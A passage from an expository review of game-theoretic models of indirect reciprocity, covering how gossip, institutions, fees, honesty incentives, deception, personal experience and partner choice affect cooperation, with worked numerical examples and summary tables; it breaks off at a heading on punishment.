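3. People compare payoffs and tend to imitate those who earn more. The available strategies are unconditional cooperation, defection and discrimination.

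If nobody mishears, copying doesn't change how many people think well of Bob on average. It only makes them agree. In any round, Alice and Charlie pick the same person out of N with probability 1/N, and then they hold the same opinion of Bob. Otherwise they copy two different people, who are as likely to disagree as Alice and Charlie were before. Each round therefore multiplies the chance of disagreement by 1 − 1/N, and T rounds multiply it by about e^(−τ), where τ is T/N. In terms of h, the chance that one person thinks another is good, and h_G, the chance that a second person shares this good opinion,

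1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ).

Gossip therefore takes a population from independent opinions, when τ is 0, towards public assessment as τ grows.

### The threshold under Stern Judging

Suppose b is twice c and observers misjudge 2 per cent of acts. Discriminators are then stable under Stern Judging if b/c > 1/((2h_G − 1)(1 − 2μ)), the condition given earlier, with μ = 0.02. The necessary amount of gossip follows in three steps:

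- The condition requires h_G to be above about 0.76.
- A donor looks good to observers who share her opinion of the recipient, unless they make an error. Two people disagree with probability 2h(1 − h_G), so h = 0.98 − 0.96 × 2h(1 − h_G), which gives h ≈ 0.67.
- Gossip must therefore shrink disagreement by a factor of (1 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.67), or about 0.73, which means τ ≈ 0.32.

In a group of 100, that takes 32 rounds of gossip between one set of observations and the next. If b is five times c, h_G needs to exceed only 0.60, which takes about 11 rounds. The threshold is lower because a good reputation that brings larger benefits is worth earning even if fewer people agree about it.

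Discriminators can be stable and still refuse each other often. At the threshold they help in 67 per cent of encounters if b is 2c, and in only 56 per cent if b is 5c. The same equations show what further gossip adds in a group of 100:

| Rounds of gossip | Two people disagree about a third | Discriminators help each other | Discriminators are stable if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | never stable |
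| 10 | 45% | 55% | 5.6c |
| 30 | 33% | 66% | 2.1c |
| 50 | 21% | 78% | 1.4c |
| 100 | 4% | 94% | 1.09c |
| 200 | 1% | 97% | 1.05c |

When b is 5c, a community needs about 11 rounds to keep defectors out but closer to 100 to get most of the benefit of cooperation.

Kawakatsu and colleagues tested discriminators only against unconditional cooperators and defectors. Murase and Hilbe derived the same threshold by their own method and showed that, above it, discriminators resist every other action rule, including helping at random. A population of defectors also remains stable, however much its members gossip.

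Simple Standing needs gossip for a different reason. With 2 per cent error, discriminators resist defectors without any gossip if b is more than about 1.2c, but they resist unconditional cooperators only if they can be fairly sure that others share their bad opinions. Murase and Hilbe's conditions imply that this takes about 61 rounds among 100 people when b is 2c and about 154 when b is 5c. A larger benefit therefore calls for more gossip under Simple Standing, because a discriminator who refuses the wrong person has more to lose, whereas it calls for less under Stern Judging. Too little gossip may do less harm under Simple Standing, though, because discriminators mixed with unconditional cooperators might still keep defectors out.

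### Why the number of rounds grows with the population

In each round, every person in a group of 100 borrows an opinion about each of the 99 others, so 11 rounds come to about 1,100 borrowed opinions per person between two observations. Reaching the same value of τ in a group of 1,000 takes 113 rounds, or about 113,000 borrowed opinions per person. Kawakatsu and colleagues point out that in an infinitely large population, no finite number of rounds would increase agreement. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions may limit the size of cooperative groups.

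Such a limit would depend heavily on how people use what they hear. Copying one random person is slow because two people rarely happen to copy the same one. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), each program in a population of learning programs instead averages the opinions of all programs within a set distance. If that distance covers the whole population, a single exchange gives everyone the same opinion. The large numbers above therefore mostly reflect an inefficient way of gossiping and are poor estimates of how much people would have to talk.

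### Consulting a single source

Kawakatsu and colleagues also modelled gossip with one source. After each set of observations, one randomly chosen person becomes the source for everybody. Each of the others adopts the source's opinion of Bob with probability Q and otherwise keeps their own. Alice and Charlie are certain to agree if both consult the source, which happens with probability Q². If only one of them does, they still hold two independently formed opinions. Consulting the source therefore multiplies disagreement by 1 − Q², which is exactly what gossip among peers does when

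τ = −ln(1 − Q²).

People reach the threshold by consulting the source 33 per cent of the time at b = 5c and 52 per cent of the time at b = 2c, regardless of population size. In a group of 100 with b at 5c, each person borrows about 33 opinions from the source instead of 1,100 from peers and agrees with others just as often. The source sees no more than anyone else and makes as many errors, so the advantage comes entirely from everyone listening to the same person.

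Q² also has the same role as E, the probability that an observer judges a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. At b = 5c, observers would need to do this in only about 11 per cent of their judgements.

Kawakatsu and colleagues leave open what happens when several sources contradict one another. Their reasoning extends to the case in which people choose at random among k equally popular sources. Two people who both consult a source choose the same one with probability 1/k, so Q²/k replaces Q². Even if everybody always consulted a source, Stern Judging would be stable with at most nine sources when b = 5c, and at most three when b = 2c.

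### Errors and bias in transmission

Suppose now that one time in a hundred, a listener misunderstands the speaker and comes away with the opposite opinion. After 32 rounds of gossip, a person whom 90 per cent of the group considered good at the start is considered good by only 71 per cent on average. In a group of 100, the chance that two people disagree about this person rises from 18 to about 36 per cent, whereas gossip without errors would have lowered it to 13 per cent.

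Kawakatsu and colleagues found that such errors increase the amount of gossip that cooperation needs. They also found that errors raise the minimum benefit even with unlimited gossip, so more gossip cannot fully make up for them.

The effect changes if most errors go in one direction. With b at 5c, a bias towards good reports reduced the amount of gossip Stern Judging needed. A slight bias towards bad reports increased it, but a strong one could reduce it again if errors were frequent. In some cases, strongly biased gossip worked better than error-free gossip, whichever way the bias went.

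This makes sense because one-sided errors push everyone towards the same opinion. Under Stern Judging, a donor can keep a good reputation by refusing someone whom everybody considers bad, even if everybody is wrong. Simple Standing and Shunning lack this effect. Under both, a bias towards bad reports makes it harder for discriminators to resist defectors, and a bias towards good reports makes it easier.

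When gossip is biased toward the negative, discriminators need less of it to resist invasion, but people who get a bad name from false reports still lose help. The model assumes that everyone has the same bias. Someone with a motive to lie would probably speak well of friends and badly of rivals, and such lies need not lead to agreement about reputations.

### Institutions that announce reputations

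A community can also set up a permanent source of information about reputations. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models an institution whose members judge people separately and then announce a joint verdict. A strict two-member institution calls someone good only when both members approve, while a tolerant one requires only one approval. An institution with one member amounts to ordinary public assessment.

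In simulations with 50 people and b = 5c, a suitable institution produced high cooperation under all four rules. Strict institutions worked best under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, and tolerant ones under image scoring and Shunning. An institution usually needed only two members. Under image scoring and Shunning, a tolerant two-member institution overlooks a donor's refusal to help a bad recipient if one member saw the refusal but the other saw the donor do something good. This applies the "look twice, forgive once" rule on behalf of the whole community.

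People would still have to trust the institution more than their own judgement. Radzvilavicius and colleagues tested whether they might by introducing a single follower of the institution into a population of discriminators who judged for themselves. Under Stern Judging, when cooperating gave the recipient five times what the donor gave up (b = 5c), the follower's strategy spread if the institution was strict but not if it was tolerant.

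Trust in the strict institution begins to spread because its followers help less often than other people. When people judge privately under Stern Judging, each observer approves of half the population, so two independent members of an institution both approve of only a quarter. A lone follower of a strict institution therefore helps in 25 per cent of encounters instead of 50. She saves c each time she refuses, and her reputation doesn't suffer, because half of all private observers approve of her whatever she does. A lone follower of a tolerant institution helps in 75 per cent of encounters, which leaves her worse off. Cooperation improves only when there are enough followers to benefit from agreeing with one another.

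Once nearly everyone follows an institution, the habit is hard to break. Someone who goes back to her own judgement will sometimes refuse to cooperate with a person everyone else considers good, and she gets a bad reputation for it.

### Paying for the institution

Judging people and announcing the results takes effort. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, calculated how much people would pay an institution to do it. Under Stern Judging with private opinions, defectors take over and everybody earns 0. With a one-member institution and 2 per cent error, everybody earns (b − c) × 0.98, or 3.92 per round when b is 5 and c is 1. A self-interested person would accept a tax of up to that amount, or less if people could reach some agreement without the institution, for example by gossiping.

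The institution can deter tax evasion by giving evaders a bad reputation. It pays nothing for this because discriminators punish the evaders, and save c by doing so. A discriminator gains nothing by evading if the chance of detection in each round exceeds the tax as a share of the maximum. For example, a tax of 10 per cent of the maximum requires a detection rate above 10 per cent.

Defectors might also try to buy a good reputation by bribing a judge. In a population of 1,000, a tax of 10 per cent of the maximum gives a single judge a salary of 392 per round. The judge loses this salary if auditors discover a bribe, and so will accept only a bribe large enough to cover the risk. Kessinger and Plotkin's payoffs imply that bribing defectors earn less than honest taxpayers once the chance of discovery exceeds about 0.4 per cent per round. In a population of 50, where the salary is only 19.6,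 the chance must exceed 7.5 per cent. High taxes can protect cooperation by raising the judge's salary, and with it the bribe a judge would accept.

This calculation covers one briber at a time. A judge who has already taken a bribe risks the same salary however many more they accept, so they could sell further good reputations cheaply. The result is better evidence that audits can stop bribery from starting than that they could end it once it was common.

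### Gossip among people who know each other

Real gossip is more selective than in all these models, where anyone can learn anything about anyone. Majewski and Giardini (2024), in *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks*, cite a study of organisations in which only 1 per cent of the possible combinations of speaker, listener and subject occurred. Mohtashemi and Mui had already moved away from random mixing in the model mentioned earlier, where people who receive help also gain the donor's acquaintances. Later simulations looked at both who meets whom and who talks to whom.

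In *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, Giardini and Vilone (2016) studied groups that share the proceeds of a common project. Each contributor gives up 1, and every member of the group, including the contributor, receives 0.85 in return. Cooperators always contribute and defectors never do, so reputation affects only who gets into a group. Some members are fixed, and they fill the remaining places with people they do not, on average, think badly of. Between projects, people pass on scores based on their own experience and on what they have heard, and listeners average these scores with their own.

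Cooperators beat defectors after two stages of gossip in groups of 20, but they needed at least five in groups of four. When groups of four could not choose any of their members, cooperation disappeared even with five stages. The number of stages is an imperfect measure of gossip, however, because each stage comes with another round of the project, which gives people more personal experience. In large groups, they also meet more people each round. The simulations don't separate the effect of gossip from that of personal experience.

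Giardini and Vilone found that in groups of four, listeners could mistake nearly half of all good reports for bad ones without reducing the survival of cooperators. Mistaking bad reports for good ones did more harm, and making both kinds of error did the most.

This seems to contradict the finding that a bias towards good reports helps cooperation because the two models start from different situations. Kawakatsu and colleagues asked whether a population of discriminators could keep out rare defectors, and in such a population most bad reputations are mistakes. In the group simulations, half of the people start as defectors, and a defector admitted to a group by mistake exploits everyone in it. An optimistic bias therefore helps a community that already cooperates but is dangerous in one that has not yet got rid of its defectors.

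Majewski and Giardini's model, GODS (Gossip-Oriented Dilemma Simulator), restricts gossip much more. Its 16 to 36 agents talk along networks of friendship and dislike recorded in real organisations. Whether an agent repeats a piece of gossip depends on how the speaker, the listener and the subject get on, and on whether the gossip is good or bad. Agents again pass on a score, based on the speaker's own dealings with the subject. In most versions, at most ten pieces of gossip circulate after each round.

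The agents play the Trust Game. One player hands over some money, which triples on the way, and the other decides whether to return any of it. Cooperators refuse partners with a poor reputation, while defectors usually keep whatever they get.

Cooperators ended up richer than defectors in 31 per cent of runs with local gossip, compared with 43 per cent when everyone knew the average of everyone's experiences. With local gossip, cooperators often did not know whom to avoid. They trusted strangers by default, and many of the strangers were defectors. Because money triples whenever someone hands it over, this trust made the population richer as a whole. But most of the gain went to the defectors, whose average wealth rose by about 8 units, while the cooperators' rose by 0.5.

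The detailed rules about friends and enemies mattered little. When agents passed gossip along the network without regard to who liked whom, cooperators did about as well. Local gossip is therefore at a disadvantage in this model mainly because too little information arrives, whoever sends it. Cooperators did better when they could drop bad partners and seek out others with a good reputation.

These percentages are averages over many settings, including different shares of defectors and different standards for a good reputation, so they depend on which settings were chosen. The agents also never change type, so the model compares the types' earnings but does not show which type would spread. If agents imitated whichever type was richer, defectors would become more common in more than half of the runs, even when everyone shared all their information.

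## Why anyone would gossip, and do so truthfully

In nearly all of these models, people gossip because the rules make them. Real people can stay silent or lie, so a community that relies on gossip has a second problem of cooperation. It takes the form of an argument with four premises:

1. Cooperation among strangers depends on accurate information about how people have behaved.
2. Gathering this information and passing it on costs the individual something.
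3. Everyone benefits from the information, including people who contribute none.
4. A speaker gains nothing by telling the truth instead of a lie.

If providing information takes effort but using it does not, self-interested people will leave the work to others. And liars can become common if honesty brings no advantage. In both cases, reputations stop reflecting behavior and cooperation fails.

Earlier sections support the first premise, and the second is plausible. The psychologist Michele Gelfand told Stanford University (2024) that gossip takes considerable time and energy and gives away potentially valuable information. In the experiments reported in *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, people shared less when they were charged for sharing and when they faced competition. The other two premises are easier to challenge.

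### When judging people takes effort

Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, consider a community with one shared list of reputations. Some discriminators pay k per round to maintain the list, but all discriminators can read it. A discriminator who doesn't pay gives and receives the same help as one who does, and so earns exactly k more. This holds under every assessment rule, however small k is. In a large population the payers disappear, nobody maintains the list, and cooperation ends. Suzuki and Kimura (2013) had already found that indirect reciprocity breaks down when information has a price.

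Hiding the list from people who don't pay for it would not help much. In the running example, a donor without the list can help everybody and lose only 0.116 per turn as donor under Stern Judging and 0.02 under Simple Standing, so a self-interested donor would pay no more than that to see it. The information is worth so little because bad recipients are rare when cooperation is working.

Sasaki and colleagues' solution is to collect k in advance and record who has paid. Discriminators then help only people who have paid and also have a good reputation. Let e be the chance that intended help fails. Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, a population of payers is stable if

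k < (b − c)(1 − e)/(1 + e).

The right-hand side is what each person earns from cooperation before paying. Anyone who doesn't pay gets no help and earns nothing. With b = 5, c = 1 and e = 0.02, people would pay up to 3.84 per round, far more than the 0.116 the information is worth to a single donor. Punishing evaders is free, as in Kessinger and Plotkin's tax model.

This solution can still fail. When there are no evaders, someone who pays but also helps people who haven't paid earns as much as everyone else. Such people can become common by chance, and evaders can then return. Sasaki and colleagues report preliminary results suggesting that occasional errors in recording payments would prevent this, since errors create a few apparent evaders for the strict discriminators to refuse.

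Whether everyone ends up paying depends on the starting population. In an example with b = 1.5, c = 1 and k = 0.3, about 61.5 per cent of possible starting populations reached that outcome. A population of defectors has no reason to start paying. An advance fee also suits an institution better than a group of neighbours, who gossip without anyone collecting a fee.

### How gossipers can gain from talking

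Informal gossip could survive if gossipers got something in return, but early models did not address this. In 1993, Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modelled individuals who choose partners by reputation and exchange information when they meet. Gossip promoted cooperation in their model, but Pan (2021) points out in *The Role of Gossip in the Evolution of Cooperation* that Enquist and Leimar built the spread of information into their equations. The model therefore couldn't show why anyone would gossip.

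Pan, Hsiao and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the evolution of gossip*, let gossiping itself evolve. Each agent in their simulation either always gossips or never does, and also has one of six strategies for a game in which both players can help each other, with b = 3 and c = 1. The table gives the long-run shares reported in CDDRL's *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation*, a summary of the study from a Stanford research centre:

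| Strategy | Cooperates with | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitive | partners it believes will not let themselves be exploited | 57% |
| Opportunist | gossipers only | 18% |
| Virtuous | partners it expects to cooperate | third most common |
| Unconditional cooperator | everyone | 5% or less |
| Unconditional defector | nobody | 5% or less |
| Reverse opportunist | non-gossipers only | 5% or less |

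About 90 per cent of agents became gossipers, and agents cooperated 78 per cent of the time.

Pan's thesis describes an earlier version of the model in more detail. The model has 200 agents in a network, each with about 20 neighbours. Each agent keeps a table of how likely every other agent is to have each strategy. In every cycle, a few agents play the game, many pairs talk about neighbours they have in common, and two agents get the chance to copy a neighbour. They usually copy neighbours who earn more.

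Gossipers become more common because opportunists treat them well and exploit everyone else. Opportunists do this because, once gossip circulates, agents who pay attention to reputations do well and a bad reputation lowers an agent's payoff. With 18 per cent opportunists and b = 3, a gossiper can expect 0.18 × 3 = 0.54 more per encounter from opportunists than a non-gossiper can. Other agents therefore copy gossipers, so more gossip circulates and reputation matters even more.

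When Pan left opportunists out, gossip still made agents better informed and more cooperative, but it gave gossipers no advantage. They made up about half the population, the share expected by chance, and a charge of just 1 per cent of c per piece of gossip sharply reduced their numbers. With opportunists included, a substantial share of agents still gossiped when the charge was 5 per cent of c.

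Opportunists also mislead people by acting like virtuous agents when dealing with gossipers, so beliefs about them are often wrong. Cooperation was still higher with this pretence than without it, because nearly everyone was a gossiper and opportunists had few people left to exploit.

The simulation gives good reason to doubt that the benefits of gossip go equally to everyone, but its result depends on all agents knowing who gossips. The model doesn't include agents who merely look like gossipers. Such agents would get the same protection from opportunists without talking. If talking took any effort, they should be able to spread, and the free-rider problem would return. Being known as a gossiper may also be harmful, because people who discover who spoke badly of them can retaliate.

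The high rate of cooperation also depends on the assumption that two exploitive agents who recognize each other will cooperate, because exploitive agents are the majority. Pan defends this assumption by arguing that shrewd players would rather cooperate than both lose. In a single encounter, however, each would still earn more by defecting.

Finally, gossipers in the model always report what they believe. It can explain why people talk, but not why they tell the truth.

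### What a speaker gains from the truth

A speaker may care what happens to the listener or to the person under discussion. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, describe this with two numbers: the speaker's stake in the listener, L, and the speaker's stake in the target, T. A stake is positive if the speaker benefits when the other person does well, as with a friend, and negative if the speaker loses by it, as with a rival. The speaker's payoff is

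L × (listener's payoff) + T × (target's payoff),

and the speaker should tell the truth if it makes this sum larger than a lie would.

Suppose the listener is about to decide whether to help the target in a donation game. The listener believes whatever the speaker says and helps only if the speaker calls the target a cooperator. Helping takes c from the listener and gives b to the target, so praise changes the speaker's payoff by Tb − Lc. Let b = 5 and c = 1, and let the speaker have a stake of 0.5 in a friend and −0.5 in a rival:

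| Listener | Target | Speaker's gain from praising the target | Best thing to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| friend | friend | 2 | "cooperator" |
| friend | rival | −3 | "defector" |
| rival | friend | 3 | "cooperator" |
| rival | rival | −2 | "defector" |

If Alice is talking to a friend about a rival, she should therefore call the rival a defector. This is honest if the rival refuses to help people and a lie if not.

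The best thing for a speaker to say doesn't depend on how the target behaved. Wu and colleagues' conditions for honesty about a cooperator and about a defector are exact opposites, so in this game any given pair of stakes makes a speaker honest about one and dishonest about the other. A listener can then learn from gossip whom the speaker likes, but not what the target has done.

This result assumes a single game in which helping only takes something from the listener. If the listener's own reputation matters, the truth is worth more to them. Under Stern Judging, as calculated earlier, a donor gains 3.8 by helping a good recipient and loses 5.8 by helping a bad one. A speaker who cares about the listener and has no stake in the target should then always be honest. With the stakes in the table, Alice would even warn one friend about another who had a bad reputation, since 0.5 × 5.8 is more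 than 0.5 × 5. She would still lie about a rival with a good reputation, because she values hurting the rival at 2.5 and weighs the harm to her friend at only 1.9.

These figures assume that everyone else knows the target's true reputation. If the whole community believes the lie, the listener loses no reputation by acting on it, so the speaker has less reason to protect the listener from it.

Other games reward honesty differently. In a stag hunt, where two people do best by working together, news that the target is a cooperator benefits both listener and target, so a speaker should always pass it on if they wish both well and lie if they wish both ill. Wu and colleagues' general rule is that speakers should be honest if the truth helps those they want to do well and harms those they want to do badly, and lie if it does the reverse. When the truth has mixed effects, the right choice depends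 on the size of each effect. Speakers can follow this rule with only a rough idea of their stakes, since misjudging them matters only when the truth and a lie are worth nearly the same to the speaker.

People with ties to one another can therefore gain from telling the truth, but the same ties also give them reasons to lie. Speakers in models of indirect reciprocity usually have no stake in anyone involved, so they gain nothing from telling the truth.

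### When lying can evolve

In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) let speakers' honesty evolve in the model Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak had used to show that enough gossip can correct random errors. A speaker could report their opinions truthfully, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or always say the opposite of what they thought. At the start, 80 per cent of the 100 players were honest, and 80 per cent followed a cooperative strategy suited to their norm.

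Cooperation nearly always collapsed. Out of 1,700 runs for each norm, with b between c and 5c, cooperation was still going after 10,000 generations in 96 under Simple Standing, 89 under Shunning, 2 under image scoring and none under Stern Judging. Starting with 90 per cent honest speakers and cooperative players made little difference.

Speakers gained and lost nothing by what they said, so selection favored no kind of speaker, liars included, and the mix changed at random. Random change is enough to make gossip useless. If all four kinds of speaker are equally common, for example, half of them call a good person good and half call a bad person good, so a listener learns nothing from a report.

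Lies also spread through honest people who believe them. Suppose 90 per cent of a group think well of Bob, and one person in five always says the opposite of what they think. If everyone adopts what a random other person tells them about Bob, the expected share who think well of him falls to 74 per cent. After five rounds it is 53 per cent, and more gossip would lower it further.

The survival figures are low partly because some values of the benefit b were equal to c or barely above it, where cooperation is unlikely anyway. Random chance also has a large effect in a group of 100. Honest speakers would last longer in a larger population, but nothing would bring them back once they had become rare.

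Another simulation, reported in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (2022), also found no clear reward for helpful gossip. In mixed populations, agents earned similar amounts whatever their motive for gossiping. Gossip improved cooperation slightly, but only when gossipers wanted to help others and group members were already inclined to cooperate. The study did not test whether helpful gossip would persist in an evolving population.

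### Which safeguards work against which failures

Gossip can therefore fail because people stay silent, because they make mistakes, or because they lie. These failures need different remedies:

| Failure | What can help | What does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | fees backed by refusals to help, better treatment of gossipers | asking for a second opinion, which requires even more people to speak |
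| Random error | independent sources, giving more weight to confident speakers | rewarding people simply for talking |
| Deliberate deception | shared interests, checking claims against experience, distrust of known liars | trusting confident speakers, consulting several people with the same motive |

Giving confident speakers more weight helps listeners as long as speakers are sincere. In Pan's model, a speaker who is half sure carries about 8 per cent as much weight as one who is certain. When listeners gave all speakers equal weight, gossip made beliefs less accurate than no gossip at all. But a liar can sound certain, so giving confident speakers more weight also leaves listeners more exposed to deception.

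Cross-checking, or comparing several sources, works best when their mistakes are independent. Suppose good and bad people are equally common, and each source is wrong one time in five. Two independent sources agree 68 per cent of the time, and when they agree, they are wrong in only about 6 per cent of cases. If both sources are Bob's rivals, or heard the story from the same rival, their agreement adds little or nothing.

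Personal experience is harder to fake than a rumour. Számadó and colleagues describe a 2004 model by Nakamaru and Kawata in which some defectors spread good rumours about themselves. Cooperators using a strategy similar to tit-for-tat could resist these liars if partners interacted many times, because the liars' behaviour soon gave them away. Players who passed on good rumours only when their own experience supported them could also resist. When partners interacted only a few times, the number of liars grew.

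This defence is least available among people who rarely meet twice, and they are the ones who most need indirect reciprocity. Számadó and colleagues add that a person who exposes a liar may also be lying, so accusations need checking too. They conclude that models of indirect reciprocity need another mechanism to keep people honest. Their argument is convincing for large populations of strangers but weaker for communities where speakers and listeners meet again or have friends in common.

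Listeners in such communities can also consider the speaker's motives. Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021), in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, note that people discount information when they think the speaker wants to manipulate them. Listeners could also give each person a separate reputation for honesty, so that a generous person who lies about rivals still gets help but isn't believed. Liars may adapt to this too. In the simulations of *Learned Insignificance of Credibility Signs*, manipulative agents prefer to talk to those they consider dishonest.

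### A test of cross-checking and social bonding

In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, Samu and Takács (2021) tested two safeguards on 234 students in Budapest. In each round, the students played a Prisoner's Dilemma with two partners. From the sixth round on, they could also send one another a happy, neutral or sad face about a third player, and they rated their trust in each player from 0 to 100.

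The experiment gave players a reason to lie by paying them more if their average rating was higher than that of five assigned rivals, and less if it was lower. Each point of difference was worth 20 forints when competition was high and 2 when it was low, while mutual cooperation earned each player 1,500 forints.

One group could cross-check by asking for a second message about the same person. In another, listeners could reply with gossip of their own, as a simple form of social bonding. In the control group, the second message went to a new listener and could be about someone new. Neither safeguard raised cooperation:

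| Condition | Average cooperation | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 41.8% | 47.9 |
| Social bonding | 40.3% | 41.8 |
| Cross-checking | 30.9% | 37.5 |

Players sent more negative messages about their rivals. Cross-checking stopped this when competition was low but not when it was high, so it deterred lies only when there was little to gain from them. It also meant that players heard about fewer people, because a second message about one person took the place of news about another. The two messages often conflicted, and players with cross-checking became more cautious about praising people with good reputations.

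The test of social bonding was weak, because exchanging faces with an anonymous student hardly creates the kind of stake Wu and colleagues describe. Each combination of safeguard and competition also had only two sessions, so differences between conditions may partly reflect who happened to attend.

The students did penalize silence, rating players who could have gossiped but sent nothing almost four points lower, which suggests another reason to speak up. They also gave no credit to negative messages from people with bad reputations. Reputations still reflected past behavior fairly well, and players were more likely to cooperate with those who had cooperated before. But cooperation fell from 52.1 per cent when gossip began to 29.6 per cent in the last round. Samu and Takács conclude that reliable reputations are not enough to sustain cooperation when people gain a moderate amount by defecting.

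High competition raised average cooperation from 31.7 to 43.7 per cent, although it also rewarded players for damaging their rivals' reputations. Players in this condition cooperated more even with partners they distrusted, probably to improve their own ratings.

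## Reputation combined with personal experience, partner choice and punishment

A listener who isn't sure whether to believe gossip can also use her own experience, but it may conflict with the gossip. Suppose Bob has always treated Alice well, while everyone else thinks he is selfish. The gossip may be wrong, or Bob may be kind only to people he expects to meet again. If Alice helps him, observers who follow Stern Judging will think badly of her.

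### One framework for both kinds of reciprocity

*A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) models players who can use personal experience or reputation. Random pairs from a population of n play a game in which each can help the other. Each player labels every other player good or bad, and helps those labelled good. Some players change a label only after their own encounters with that person, which is direct reciprocity. Others also change it after watching that person interact with someone else. They misread the encounters they watch with probability ε, but players never misread their own encounters.

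Two strategies can sustain full cooperation. Generous tit-for-tat relies on personal experience and sometimes forgives a refusal. Like ordinary tit-for-tat, it needs w, the chance of meeting again, to exceed c/b, or 20 per cent when b = 5 and c = 1. Generous Scoring, which also uses what players see of others, works if

w > c / (b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)).

With 50 players and 5 per cent of encounters misread, w needs to exceed only 0.6 per cent. The threshold is still only 1.9 per cent when observers misread 30 per cent of encounters, but it rises to 20 per cent when they misread 40 per cent. If they misread more than about 41 per cent, Generous Scoring cannot sustain cooperation at all. Second-hand information can therefore be quite inaccurate and still be a better guide than personal experience. If people misread their own encounters as often as observers do, direct reciprocity sustains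 cooperation only where indirect reciprocity also does.

Schmid and colleagues also let strategies spread by imitation. Indirect reciprocity did best when pairs met only occasionally, information was reliable and new strategies appeared rarely. Direct reciprocity did better when pairs met many times, even without errors, because a few reciprocators could displace defectors more easily. Under indirect reciprocity, as under image scoring, reciprocators who refuse to help defectors lose their good reputation among other reciprocators.

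A player in this model can also choose to use second-hand information only some of the time. The study proved that this never makes cooperation possible where always using it and never using it both fail. But any new observation a player uses replaces her old label for the other person. If Alice sees Bob refuse a stranger, she either ignores it or forgets how he treated her. The proof therefore doesn't cover people who remember both and weigh them against each other.

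*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) adds a third influence to the same kind of model. After being helped or refused help, a player may change her opinion of other players who weren't involved.

### Forgiving one bad sign

The strategy *tolerant integrated reciprocity* keeps the two facts separate. A player refuses to help only if her partner has defected against her and also has a bad reputation. Alice would therefore help Bob, and she would also help someone who had once refused her but was otherwise well regarded. *Reputation or personal experience?* reports simulations, with errors in both behavior and assessment, in which this strategy sustained cooperation under more norms than reputation alone did. It was most robust when combined with Standing.

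Tolerance reduces wrongful refusals but also lets more defectors through. Suppose each source wrongly condemns 5 per cent of cooperators and correctly condemns 90 per cent of defectors, and their errors are independent. Someone who relies on one source refuses partners at these rates, while someone who refuses only those condemned by both sources refuses 0.25 per cent of cooperators and 81 per cent of defectors. By the condition h − k > c/b from the first section, the benefit must then exceed 1.24c instead of 1.18c. This is a small loss if each wrongful refusal would otherwise lead to others.

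Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026), in *A model of local and global reciprocity*, modelled a large population divided into small neighbourhoods. People have personal knowledge only of their neighbours, remembering each one's latest action within the neighbourhood, and know strangers only by public reputation. Observers judge everyone by image scoring, which counts actions towards both neighbours and strangers. The model includes errors of action and of assessment.

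Unlike people who use image scoring alone, people who play tit-for-tat with neighbours and discriminate among strangers by reputation can resist invasion by both defectors and unconditional cooperators. This requires small neighbourhoods and a suitable proportion of interactions with neighbours and strangers. The test for invasion compares an invader's payoff with that of her neighbours, who receive much of any extra help she gives. This comparison probably makes it harder for unconditional cooperators to succeed.

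Resistance to invasion does not guarantee much cooperation, however. The model's equations give the following long-run rates when half of all encounters are between neighbours, each kind of error occurs 2 per cent of the time, and everyone discriminates among strangers:

| When people help a neighbour | Encounters that lead to help |
|---|---|
| If the neighbour's last local action was to help | 2% |
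| If the neighbour's public reputation is good | 33% |
| Only if both are good | 2% |
| Unless both are bad | 92% |

Under strict tit-for-tat, neighbours copy an accidental refusal, and nothing restores the lost help. The forgiving rule in the last row lets someone who has refused a neighbour win back help through a good public reputation. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that forgiving rules produced the most cooperation and could often resist unconditional cooperators and defectors. Forgiving a neighbour's bad behaviour tended to matter more than forgiving a bad public reputation.

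### Choosing partners and signalling quality

So far, the donor has had no choice of recipient. If people can choose whom to deal with, helping may benefit the donor by attracting partners. Suppose a generous act raises Alice's chance of being chosen as a business partner by p, and the partnership is worth V to her. She gains by helping if pV > c. Whoever chooses her makes no sacrifice, because a generous partner is worth having, whereas indirect reciprocity depends on a later donor who is willing to give up c.

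If only the most generous candidate gets the partnership, candidates have a reason to give more than their rivals. Biologists call this competitive altruism. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a partnership worth 10, and neither can recover what they give. This is an all-pay auction, and in equilibrium each rival gives 5 on average, so together they give away, on average, as much as the partnership is worth.

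Partner choice can also be part of indirect reciprocity. In Roberts's 2015 model, donors can choose to help any member of their group or nobody. Image scoring then produces almost full cooperation instead of the usual cycles. Donors can pass over a defector without damaging their own score, because they can help someone else instead. This removes the disadvantage of discriminating but doesn't create an advantage, since helping a defector would earn the same credit.

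In costly signalling, helping reveals something about the helper that is hard to fake, such as wealth or skill. Suppose a favourable response from onlookers is worth 3. A rich person who loses 1 by making a gift will make it, while a poor person who would lose 5 by making the same gift will not, so the gift shows who is rich. The recipient's benefit b doesn't enter this calculation, so burning the money in public could work equally well.

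The three explanations can all apply to the same generous act, but they make different predictions:

| | Indirect reciprocity | Partner choice | Costly signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rewards the helper | a later donor, who gives up c | someone who wants a good partner | someone who wants a capable mate or ally |
| What reputation reveals | how the helper treated others | how the helper will treat a partner | wealth, skill or strength |
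| What should happen | people refuse those with bad reputations | generosity rises when people compete to be chosen | people who can give most easily give most, even if the gift is of little use |

An experiment that finds more generosity in front of an audience therefore doesn't distinguish between these explanations. To do so, it would have to vary whether observers can choose partners, or test whether a display that requires the same sacrifice but helps no one earns the same response.

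### When punishment adds something

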